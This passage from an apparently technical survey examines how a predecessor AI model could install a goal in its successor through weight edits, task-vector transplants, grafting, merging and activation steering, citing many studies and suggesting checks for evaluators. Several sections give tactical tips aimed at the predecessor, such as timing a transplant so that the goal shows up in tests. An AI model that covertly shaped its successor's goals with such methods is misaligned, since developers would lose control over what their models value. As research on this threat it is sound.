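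An editor can make the effect more selective by changing single columns of W. Each column is a fixed direction that one neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activation. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out that adding r to a column therefore works like a steering vector (a vector added to the activations while a model runs) that switches on only when that neuron is active. If a successor had a neuron that became active near the end of a report, a predecessor could add a "write a summary" direction to that neuron's column, but it would first have to find both the neuron and the direction.

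Models can already find useful directions themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model compared its activations on answers that it finished with those on answers that ran out of space. It then removed 5% of the resulting direction from the two matrices that write its eighth layer's output. The edit improved its accuracy on new problems, and edits in a second series of sessions raised accuracy by up to 6.6 percentage points. Among smaller models, however, a 9-billion-parameter model's edit cut its score from 47.5% to zero, and a 4-billion-parameter model solved no problems in any of its own tests after editing itself.

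The 27-billion-parameter model's own tests were an unreliable measure of how much it had gained. It tried the edit on 20 practice problems, then expanded the set to 30 and then 39, with three answers to each problem, and measured gains of 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 percentage points. These were net gains of two, one and ten correct answers, so nine of the final ten came from the last nine problems. A predecessor that edits its successor needs more practice problems than this.

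### Editing compared with prompting and document training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough comparison of ways to implant a fact. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually one at a time. Some were plausible recent events, and others were egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

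For the prompting condition, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims, each with a subject, an old object and a new object. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then measured "belief depth" in three ways. To test generalisation, they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. For example, a model given the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, or had Claude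 argue against the fact for four turns. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to see whether the model represented the fact as true.

| Test | Best prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to indirect tasks | Good | Poor | Good, except for egregious facts |
| Robustness to challenge | Poor, often dropped the fact | Poor | Good for most facts, weaker for egregious ones |
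| Probe trained on general knowledge | Mostly classed the fact as true | Poor | Mostly classed the fact as true |
| Probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods | Detected them | Detected them | Missed the most plausible ones |

In the last test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probes missed all the document-trained falsehoods about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. They detected most of the others. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves an implanted fact, since the training texts may leave other marks.

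Document training did not always produce a consistent belief. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, given up to about 1,200 tokens to think, changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases.

AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without its consequences. Slocum and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to the key, which AlphaEdit takes from the activations at the last token of the subject. Those activations also contain information about the sentence so far, so a claim with a lot of context gives a noisy key. But a claim with little context, such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%", doesn't connect with the rest of the story.

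Using more computing power to write many more versions of each claim brought no consistent gain. The shape of the update isn't the obstacle either, because LoRA adapters of rank 1, which also add one column multiplied by one row to a weight matrix, implanted the facts well after ten passes through the documents. The variety of the documents mattered more. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at indirect tasks.

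A fair point in AlphaEdit's favor is that document training also made the model bring up the implanted subject in conversations only distantly related to it. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting each document with a fixed marker reduced this but did not eliminate it. A successor trained on documents about summaries might likewise talk about summaries too often.

The comparison covered facts, and Slocum and colleagues name values as an open question. It is still a useful guide for a predecessor, because their long descriptions are more like a goal than single-sentence facts are. A long description and a goal both have many consequences that the model has to work out for itself.

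### Why a goal is harder to edit than a fact

A preference for closing summaries has no single subject and object to overwrite. An editor could make the successor complete "A good report closes with a" with "summary" instead of "conclusion", but the successor might still never write a summary. To act on the preference, it has to detect that a document is nearly finished, determine whether readers need a summary and select what to cut if space is short. Each situation produces different keys, so an edit for one key may miss the others. An edit broad enough to reach them all will also affect unrelated text.

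Attempts to edit a model's values have often used the same format as edits to facts. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) built a set of more than 1,200 edits, each with an action, a verb and a judgement. One edit is meant to make the model say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They tested ROME and four other methods, mainly on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. They also followed good practice by testing paraphrases and neighbouring judgements that should stay the same. But successfully replacing the word would show only that the model describes cheating differently, and it might still refuse to help anyone cheat.

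Editing preferences one by one also becomes less practical as their number grows. *PersonaEdit* (2026) warns that editing all of a user's many preferences into a model may worsen catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge. It instead groups similar preferences and edits in only a few representative ones. That may work for related tastes, but a predecessor using this method to give its successor a goal would still have to check that the successor applies the goal in cases the chosen examples don't cover.

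### An edit that changed a priority

Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, came closer to editing a goal. The models choose between a workshop that helps more people and one that would keep a promise. In the main experiment, the model reads the descriptions and scores each workshop as n + w, where n is the number of people it helps and w is a learned weight for the commitment. Training set w at about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, so the models almost always kept their commitments.

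The edit lowered the weights to 2.5 and 4.5. The edited model should break an ordinary promise if the other workshop, with no promise attached, helps at least three more people, and a formal pledge if that workshop helps at least five more. Ji tested six separately trained models and counted a choice only if the model made the same one when the order of the options was reversed.

| Edit | Kept ordinary promise, gap 1–2 | Broke ordinary promise, gap 3–6 | Kept formal pledge, gap 1–4 | Broke formal pledge, gap 5–6 |
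|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Both weights lowered | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Random change of equal size | 56.7% | 47.5% | 97.9% | 6.7% |
| Choice replaced by "which helps more people?" | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The models' accuracy on factual questions did not change. In every incorrect response on the large-gap pledge cases, the model misread the number of people, sometimes mistaking a room number for it. The edit's one side effect was to create ties between formal pledges and ordinary promises. Because the new weights differ by exactly two, the options tied whenever the ordinary promise helped two more people, and the model then chose whichever came first. Setting the pledge weight at 4.6 would have avoided those ties without moving either threshold.

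The bottom row of the table shows that a shortcut can easily be mistaken for a changed priority. In a separate experiment with 12 simpler models, a language model serving as research assistant proposed copying the weights for the question "which option helps more people?" over those for "which should the group choose?". The models then chose the larger group in 100% of conflicts, up from zero, and their accuracy on the factual questions did not fall. Ji then rescored the answers against a goal that requires keeping promises when the groups are close in size, and found that the edited models kept none of those promises. Evaluators therefore need to test an edited successor on cases where the target goal and the obvious shortcut lead to different choices.

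Ji's result is the clearest demonstration that a weight edit can change a trade-off without changing factual judgement. But Ji designed the model so that two known numbers controlled the trade-off, whereas an ordinary language model has no weight labelled "promises".

### Could better interpretability make it work?

The strongest case for editing goals is that the successor may already have most of the representations a new goal requires. A model that can write a good summary on request, for example, has some internal representation of summarising and of what readers need. An editor who understood those representations would only have to connect them to the model's choice of what to write. The edit might be small, and the successor could apply the new preference wherever the existing concepts apply. Editing could also avoid the incidental habits that models pick up from training examples.

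*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives this argument some support. In it, AI models edited rules into a language model, such as giving a word's antonym, translating it into French or adding seven to a number. Unlike a fact, a rule has to work for many inputs. Across six rules, the unedited model averaged 0.3% with no examples in its prompt and 89.3% with 16. GPT-6 Astra's edits averaged 92.6% and Claude Opus 5.5's 90.4%, while edits calculated by a fixed script reached only 56% to 59%. These rules are much simpler than a preference, but they show that an edit doesn't need a single subject and object.

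An editor might also be able to convert a prompt into a change in weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on a finding that a prompt's influence on a model is mathematically equivalent to an implicit change in its weights. A prompt can already make a successor favour summaries in a wide range of documents. If an editor could calculate one fixed change with the same effect, it would not need to locate the goal in the weights. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned prompted beliefs when challenged, and such an edit might have the same weakness.

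AI models are also getting better at reading weights. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could interpret, repair and write small networks directly, an approach they called weight-space programming. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that the ability appeared in steps between late 2025 and September 2026. In one test, two models each translated a network that plays the game Breakout into ordinary code, and both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

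Reading a language model's values is harder. Takehi and colleagues found that the AI could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic from the weights alone, though it could after inspecting their attention patterns (which parts of a text a model draws on at each step). When Kundu repeated the test with Claude in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude identified the sycophantic model from the weights in all six runs, which would happen by guessing about once in 64 attempts. But when Claude was asked what other networks had learned from, its answers often followed prior expectations. For example, it named English in all 15 runs on language.

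A successful edit doesn't always show that the editor understood the model, either. Kundu's Claude edited a small model's weights, with 50 chances to run the model on practice problems, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 6.7% to 58.1%. Rescaling some of the weights, with no other edits, produced 14 or 15 of those 51 points and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor may find an edit that improves a benchmark by search, without understanding the weights. A predecessor might also install a goal by search, but it would then have less reason to expect the goal to hold in situations it hadn't tried.

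*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested AI agents on 42 tasks that involve reading and changing weights. Frontier agents could not yet patch language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a hard one. A predecessor that cannot make this distinction may use up a fixed budget trying to edit a goal into its successor when fine-tuning would have worked.

Better interpretability alone may not be enough. Ji cites work by Hase and colleagues in which causal tracing failed to identify the best layer for editing a fact, so an editor who knows where a model stores a fact may still not know where to change it. For now, a predecessor would do better to install the goal with documents and examples, then try small directional edits to correct what remains. Evaluators can measure how much editing adds to training by saving the weights before and after the edits and scoring both versions.

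## Merging models and transplanting weight differences

A predecessor can also change its successor by reusing training that has already taken place. It fine-tunes a model on the target goal, subtracts the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights, and adds the result to the successor:

d = fine-tuned weights − starting weights

new weights = successor weights + a · d

The weight difference d, also called a task vector, records everything the training changed, and the number a sets how strongly to apply it. If the successor is the model that the fine-tuning started from, a = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model and a = 0.5 applies half of each change. If the successor is a different model, the predecessor is trying to transplant the goal without training the successor. Each number in d must correspond to a weight in the successor, so the two models must have the same architecture and size.

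Averaging several models uses the same arithmetic. When K models start from the same weights, their average equals those weights plus 1/K of each model's difference from them. A goal that only one of four models has therefore enters the average at a quarter of its strength.

### Combining two differences

Suppose one difference comes from training a model to end documents with a summary, and another from training it to present information in tables. Here are invented values for three weights, with a = 1:

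| Weight | Summary difference | Table difference | Plain addition | TIES-merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| B | +0.60 | −0.50 | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| C | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 | 0 |

Both differences raise weight A, so adding them raises it more than either training run did. They change weight B in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so the merged model may lose part of both preferences.

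TIES-merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to reduce such interference. It first sets the smallest changes in each difference to zero, which removes weight C here. For each remaining weight, it compares the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones, then averages the changes on the larger side and ignores the others. Weight B therefore keeps the whole change from the summary training and none from the table training. TIES selects changes only by size, so it may discard the one that matters more to the target goal.

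Another method, DaRE, randomly sets a fraction p of the changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the remaining changes double, and the average change stays the same. When two weight differences are merged this way, only about a quarter of the weights receive a change from both.

### Adding a personality trait

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested whether personality traits can be scaled and added like quantities. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues that showed a high or low level of one "Big Five" trait, such as extraversion. They then subtracted the original model's weights from those of each fine-tuned copy. They added each of the ten differences back to the original model at strengths from 0.1 to 2, interviewed the merged model with a standard personality questionnaire, and had a GPT model score the answers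 from 1 to 5.

For single traits, the correlation between strength and score was above 0.9. Agreeableness could be set anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9, and strengths above 1 made a trait more pronounced than in the fine-tuned model. Instruction-following scores stayed stable. A predecessor could use this to adjust how strongly its successor prefers summaries without retraining it for each setting.

Combining five traits worked less well. Instruction following got worse once the five strengths added up to more than 2, so Sun and colleagues kept each strength between 0.1 and 0.4. With plain addition, the average correlation fell to about 0.58. TIES made almost no difference, and DaRE raised it to 0.65. Describing the traits in a prompt reached 0.83, higher than any of the merges. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the weight differences, all of which contain a general change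 towards chatty, personal dialogue. The narrower range of strengths probably contributed too, because a correlation is harder to see when the settings vary less.

Subtracting a weight difference did not cleanly produce the opposite trait. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait difference raised the trait score, but in their results the score fell below the original model's for all five traits. Some answers also included disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. An evaluator who wants a successor with the opposite preference as a control should train one instead.

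The differences also changed the personality of role-playing, Korean, Chinese and image-reading models. For example, the extraversion score of a model trained to play Beethoven rose from 2.4 to 3.9. These models all came from the Llama 3.1 family, so the experiment shows that the differences transfer between closely related models. For the Beethoven, Korean and image-reading models, Sun and colleagues also kept only 60% of the difference that had specialised the model and applied the personality difference at 140%. A predecessor that did this to its successor might weaken what the developer had trained the successor to do.

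### From one model version to the next

The published case closest to a predecessor and its successor involves two versions of Llama. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the difference in weights between Llama 3.0 8B Instruct and its base model and added it to the base model of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Following instructions | School maths | Competition maths | General knowledge |
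|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3.0 difference | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

Instruction following rose by 46.9 points without any training. In mathematics and general knowledge, the new model was much closer to Llama 3.0 Instruct than to Llama 3.1 Instruct, so the transplant gave it roughly the older model's abilities. If goals transfer the same way, a predecessor might be able to pass on its own goals by this method. The drawback seems to be that the successor missed the improvements in Meta's newer post-training.

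This may be an easy case because the two base models score within 2 points of each other on all six tests that Lin and colleagues used. Those tests also measured abilities, not values.

A transplant can work on a successor that has already been post-trained. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting weight difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Llama 3.1 Instruct's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 model. The weight difference from fine-tuning on Sinhala brought no gain, but Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 model.

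To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, as five model versions. Three came from the general first stage of pretraining and two from a second stage with more scientific and mathematical text. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each difference to the other checkpoints. The final checkpoint gave these results on school mathematics:

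| Change to the final checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Difference from 300,000 steps into stage one | 19.6% |
| Difference from 600,000 steps into stage one | 17.3% |
| Difference from the end of stage one | 70.3% |
| Difference from halfway through stage two | 77.1% |
| Fine-tuned directly | 75.5% |

A weight difference from a recent ancestor worked as well as training the model directly, while one from a distant ancestor destroyed most of the model's ability. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close in weight space. Closeness can't fully explain the results, though, because it is the same in both directions and the transplants were not equally effective. The difference from the end of stage one raised the next checkpoint from 64.5% to 68.6%, but the reverse transplant gave no gain (24.4% before and 22.6% after). Lin and colleagues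 also found that stronger models benefit more from a transplanted difference.

Further training repaired even the worst transplants. After the same mathematics fine-tuning, the two damaged versions of the final checkpoint reached about 79%, while the checkpoint without a transplant reached 75.5%. A predecessor that can run training jobs could therefore start from a transplant and correct it by fine-tuning.

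Lin and colleagues also carried a weight difference through the whole series. At each new version they added the latest difference, fine-tuned the model again and calculated a new difference to pass on. At the third version this gave 67.0%, compared with 60.4% for fine-tuning alone, and at the fifth it was still about 2 points ahead. This resembles a goal passing through several generations, except that each version was trained on the mathematics again. A test of transmission would have to omit that repeated training to measure how much the difference preserves by itself.

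### Teaching the base model and changing the finished one

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, transplanted beliefs in place of abilities. They call their method grafting. It trains a base model on synthetic documents, then adds the resulting difference to the post-trained version of the same model. The rearranged formula shows why this should approximate teaching the beliefs before post-training:

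post-trained + d = base + d + (post-trained − base)

The right-hand side starts with the base model's weights, adds the change from training on the documents, and then adds the change from the existing post-training. The approximation assumes that post-training would have changed the weights in the same way if the model had been trained on the documents first.

The researchers compared grafting with the usual practice of training the post-trained model on the documents directly. The documents described four unusual behaviours, such as self-promotion or giving special weight to animal welfare. The documents also mentioned invented companies and people, so the researchers could check whether the models came to believe in them. The researchers also scored, from 0 to 100, how decisively each model preferred one item to another across a fixed set of 500, with low scores indicating damage. The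 figures are averages over the four behaviours.

| Model and measure | Before | Direct training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, belief in the invented entities | 25 | 95 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B, behaviour | 25 | 61 | 54 |
| Qwen3-14B, decisiveness | 65 | 33 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, belief in the invented entities | 39 | 95 | 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, behaviour | 27 | 75 | 43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, decisiveness | 85 | 42 | 73 |

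Grafting installed the beliefs fully and did less damage than direct training, which also made models give credence to fictional things that the documents never mentioned. Qwen's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55% after direct training and to 25% after grafting. On Llama, the graft produced only about a third as much of the intended behaviour as direct training did. The gap nearly closed after a further stage of training on chat transcripts, some of which showed the behaviour.

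Grafting may do less damage partly because its effect is weaker. Nutter and colleagues checked this with five false facts on Qwen3-14B. They stopped direct training early so that both methods installed the facts about equally (84 for direct training and 82 for the graft). Decisiveness was then 33 after direct training and 60 after grafting, and grafting also preserved general ability better. The advantage therefore holds at equal strength, at least for facts, and they acknowledge that future work should make the same comparison for behaviours.

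A single weight difference can work on many versions of a model. The researchers trained adapters on OLMo-3-32B before post-training and after several of its stages, then added each adapter to every checkpoint on the same branch. Only the adapter trained before post-training left decisiveness intact, and it did so on every checkpoint. If a developer releases a successor in several versions, a single training run could therefore put the same transplanted goal in all of them.

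Nutter and colleagues also applied a graft to Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. Cho and colleagues had trained one copy on documents about a constitution, a written statement of values, and a control copy on ordinary text. In a test that tempts an AI agent to blackmail someone, the constitution copy did so 31.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32.5% after reinforcement learning, compared with 37% and 45% for the control. Nutter and colleagues took the weight difference between the two copies before post-training and added it to the post-trained control. This lowered the control's blackmail rate to 1.2% for the supervised fine-tuning version and 0.2% for the reinforcement learning version.

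The graft did so well partly because nobody trained the grafted model any further, while the constitution copy had to keep its values through post-training. The graft's low rates therefore don't show whether its effects would survive more training. A predecessor that wants a goal to show up in an immediate test should transplant it after all other training is done.

The strength a at which the weight difference is added also needs testing. When the researchers trained a base model on chat examples of bad medical advice and added the resulting weight difference to the post-trained model, emergent misalignment appeared in only 0.1% of answers at a = 1 but in about 16% at a = 3, compared with 15% after direct training. They suggest that a chat-format difference fits the post-trained weights less well than the base weights on which it was learned. A predecessor that tried only a = 1 could wrongly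 conclude that its goal had failed to transfer.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Two models are linearly connected if every mixture of their weights works about as well as they do. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), the researchers measure this with a loss barrier:

barrier = max L((1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂) − max(L(w₁), L(w₂)), for t between 0 and 1

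where w₁ and w₂ are the two models' weights and L is the loss. A barrier of zero means that nothing on the straight line between the models is worse than the worse of the two. Song and Zheng name a shared pretrained model as the most important condition for a low barrier, since fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way. The OLMo 2 results suggest that ancestry isn't enough if a great deal of training lies between the two models.

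Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can also fail because their units come in different orders. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. Unit 1 receives x, unit 2 receives −x, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2, which always equals x. A second network has the same units in the opposite order and also returns x. If we average their weights, each unit receives (x − x)/2 = 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

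The same happens to a transplanted weight difference, because a change meant for one unit is applied to an unrelated one. Even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Models fine-tuned from the same weights avoid the problem because their units keep their original order. Subliminal learning also depends on a shared starting model.

Re-basin methods are designed to undo the reordering. Git Re-Basin, by Ainsworth and colleagues, searches for the order of one network's units that makes its weights most similar to the other's. Finding the best order for all layers together is computationally intractable, so the method improves the order one layer at a time. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers have separate parts called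 heads, and mixing units from different heads breaks the model. The adapted method first matches whole heads, then reorders the units within each head, and applies the same reordering to the weight difference before adding it.

They tested it on two image models with the same architecture and different pretraining data:

| Image task | New model alone | Plain addition | Git Re-Basin | Rinaldi and colleagues' method |
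|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 49.0% | −7.6 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| House numbers | 46.0% | −22.0 | +0.8 | +3.6 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | −5.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 |

After reordering, the transplant produced a small gain instead of harm. The older model scored above 95% on these tasks after fine-tuning, so the transplant carried over no more than about a tenth of the possible improvement on any task. Rinaldi and colleagues raised the gain to about 10 points on satellite photographs and house numbers by using ten labelled examples per class to tune the transplant's strength in each layer. If goals transfer no better than image classification does, transplanting would be a poor way to install a goal in a separately pretrained successor.

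A successor with another architecture has no matching weights at all. GraftLLM, which Du, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models via Modular SkillPacks*, can still transfer abilities from Qwen-2.5-72B to Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model supplies training responses, and the smaller one trains on them with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Only then does GraftLLM calculate a difference, between the smaller model's weights after and before this training, and compress it into a removable "SkillPack". Since the transfer happens through training, GraftLLM is closer to the fine-tuning methods than to merging. (In the persona experiment, too, the only route to Llama was training data, and the gain was too small to count.)

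A SkillPack may still be useful in a test, because evaluators can remove it to recover the original successor. But Du and colleagues use a router to choose which SkillPack to apply to each kind of task. If a preference for summaries should hold everywhere, its SkillPack would need to stay on for every kind of task.

### Does a goal survive merging?

Developers may merge a successor with other models after a predecessor has installed a goal in it. Studies of safety training give some idea of what could happen to the goal. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own base model in varying proportions. The merged models' scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base models' level, while their scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. Merging can remove trained behaviour while leaving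 knowledge in place, so it could also remove an installed preference.

In *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) merged versions of Llama 3 8B and measured toxicity and usefulness.

| Model | Toxic responses | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction-tuned model | 18.4% | 78.2 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1% | 74.6 |
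| Specialist 1 | 25.8% | 82.4 |
| Specialist 2 | 24.1% | 83.1 |
| Plain averaging | 22.7% | 82.0 |
| TIES-merging | 17.6% | 81.5 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 82.0 |

The four original models have an average toxicity rate of 18.6%, so plain weight averaging produced a more toxic model than blending their behaviour would have. The merged model kept the specialists' usefulness but lost nearly all the benefit of the safety training, and a check of usefulness alone would not have revealed that loss.

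Roy and colleagues' method, AlignMerge, chooses the merged weights by minimising three terms. One keeps the result close to the specialists, another penalises movement in directions to which alignment is especially sensitive, and the third applies only when an overall alignment score drops below a set minimum. The toxicity rate rose to 14.7% without the penalty on sensitive directions and to 13.9% without the minimum score. These toxicity figures are more independent evidence than the alignment score, which the study reports as a main result but the method directly optimises. A predecessor could try the same approach with a score for its target goal, but it would first need enough examples to find the directions that matter to that goal.

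Merging can also spread an unwanted trait. Roy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, which found that a single misaligned model can dominate the safety behaviour of the merged one, with little sign of it in ordinary performance scores. This suggests that a trait doesn't always weaken in proportion to its share of the merge. Song and Zheng expect interference when weight differences overlap and point in opposite directions, but say that no complete theory yet predicts which abilities will survive. We therefore can't infer from the result for toxic behaviour whether a harmless preference would dominate or fade.

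Evaluators can find out by scoring the successor before and after each merge, and repeating the merge at the same strengths with the control predecessor's component. They should also save d and a for every addition, because subtracting a · d restores the earlier weights as long as nobody has trained the model since.

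## Steering the successor's activations

In activation steering, each time the successor processes a token, the serving software adds a vector to its activations at one or more layers:

h′ = h + a · v

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and a is the strength. A predecessor could use steering to try out a goal before training it into the successor. It could also store the vector in the weights, or use it to shape a training run.

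### Making a steering vector

To make v, the predecessor runs the successor on two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

If the preference is for closing summaries, the two sets could be the same reports with and without a summary. The subtraction then largely cancels what the sets have in common, such as the reports' subjects.

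Here is an invented example in which each activation has only two numbers. Two texts with summaries give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two without give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so v = (3, −1). For a new document with h = (2, 2), steering has these effects:

| Strength a | Steered activation |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1.5) |
| 1 | (5, 1) |
| 3 | (11, −1) |

At a = 0.5, the first number is close to the average for texts with summaries. At a = 3, it is 11, while no example exceeded 5, so the later layers receive an activation unlike those they normally process. The second number, which may encode something else needed for the document, has also changed sign.

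Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured this trade-off in Qwen3.5-27B with a vector for misaligned behaviour. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3% at a = 1 to 37.4% at a = 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at a = 3 and zero at a = 5. The fall reflected a loss of coherence rather than a return to safe behaviour. The average coherence score dropped from 94 out of 100 at a = 1 to 4 at a = 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. A predecessor that tried only the weakest and strongest settings would have concluded that the vector did almost nothing.

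### Run-time steering and stored vectors

Steering at run time works only while the vector is being added. If the developer moves the successor to other serving software, or releases the weights alone, the behaviour disappears. A predecessor that relies on steering needs continuing control over how the successor runs, which is a different permission from access to the weights during development. This helps evaluators, who can recover the original model at once by switching the steering off.

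The predecessor can make the change permanent if the layer has a bias, a fixed vector b that the layer adds to its output Wx. Replacing b with b + a·v gives

Wx + (b + a·v) = (Wx + b) + a·v

for every input x, exactly as if software had added the vector at that point. The vector is now part of the weights and goes wherever they go. The code in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) uses a similar arrangement, with one trainable vector per layer that starts at zero.

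*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias placed inside a block, before a further calculation, receives a different training gradient from a vector added directly to the activations. Many language models also lack the bias that this method needs, so the predecessor would have to add one and the serving software would have to support it.

Steering vectors that vary with the input can also be built into the weights. *WAQS* (2026) describes a steering vector that changes linearly with the activation, and folds it into a new weight matrix and bias before the model runs. *MidSteer* (2026) similarly multiplies a layer's weight matrix by a steering matrix. Neither method slows the model down. The directional edits to weight matrices described in the section on editing are related, but they only scale what a layer already outputs along a direction, whereas a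 constant vector can add to a direction even when the layer's own output along it is zero.

Storing a steering effect doesn't guarantee that it will survive further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used directional edits to make five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters answer more briefly. They then trained all the weights further, with supervised fine-tuning in one condition and reinforcement learning in another, and calculated

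preservation = (L₀ − L₂) / (L₀ − L₁)

where L₀ is the average answer length before the edit, L₁ the length after it and L₂ the length after further training. A value of 1 means that the whole effect remained.

The edit shortened answers from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens on average. After supervised fine-tuning, preservation averaged 0.73 across the five models but varied widely. The three Llama models scored between 1.00 and 1.22, Qwen3-14B scored 0.29, and SOLAR-10.7B scored −0.03.

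After reinforcement learning, the average was 1.03. This overstates how much of the edit's effect persisted, because the same training also shortened the answers of unedited models, to 95.9 tokens. The edited models averaged 59.4 tokens, which is 36.5 fewer, so about 77% of the edit's original effect remained.

Glass and colleagues also made an edit that reduced refusals. It kept only 31% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning on data that included a few refusals, even though further training never reversed more than 0.8% of either edit in the weights. An evaluator who finds an edit intact in the weights therefore can't assume that the behaviour is intact. Glass and colleagues did not test vectors stored as biases, which may be more or less durable.

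### Steering to produce training examples

A predecessor can also make a steering vector's temporary effect last by fine-tuning the successor on text written under steering. For example, it can steer a copy of the successor towards ending documents with a summary, collect the documents that the copy writes, discard those that are incoherent or have poor summaries, and fine-tune the unsteered successor on the rest. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study used a version of this method against sycophancy.

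The examples this method produces come from the successor's own weights, so apart from the summaries, they resemble what it would have written anyway. The predecessor can also reject bad outputs before they influence the weights, which it can't do with a stored vector. But any side effect of the vector that passes the filter becomes training data. Prompting the copy to write summaries would also produce examples, with less work, so a test should include prompted examples for comparison.

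### Persona vectors during training

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for producing them that needs only a written description of the trait. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a model instructed to show the trait answers questions, and a judge model keeps the answers that show it. Those answers then serve as the texts that show the behaviour.

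In preventative steering, the trainer adds the vector for an *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift towards the trait to fit the data.

As a simplified example, suppose that fitting the training examples requires an activation of 3 along the unwanted direction, and the successor's own activation there is 1. Ordinary training changes the weights to add the missing 2. If the trainer adds 2 through steering instead, the weights don't need to add anything, and the activation returns to 1 when the steering stops. If the trainer adds 3, training changes the weights to subtract 1, so when the steering stops the activation is 0 and the successor has less of the trait than it started with.

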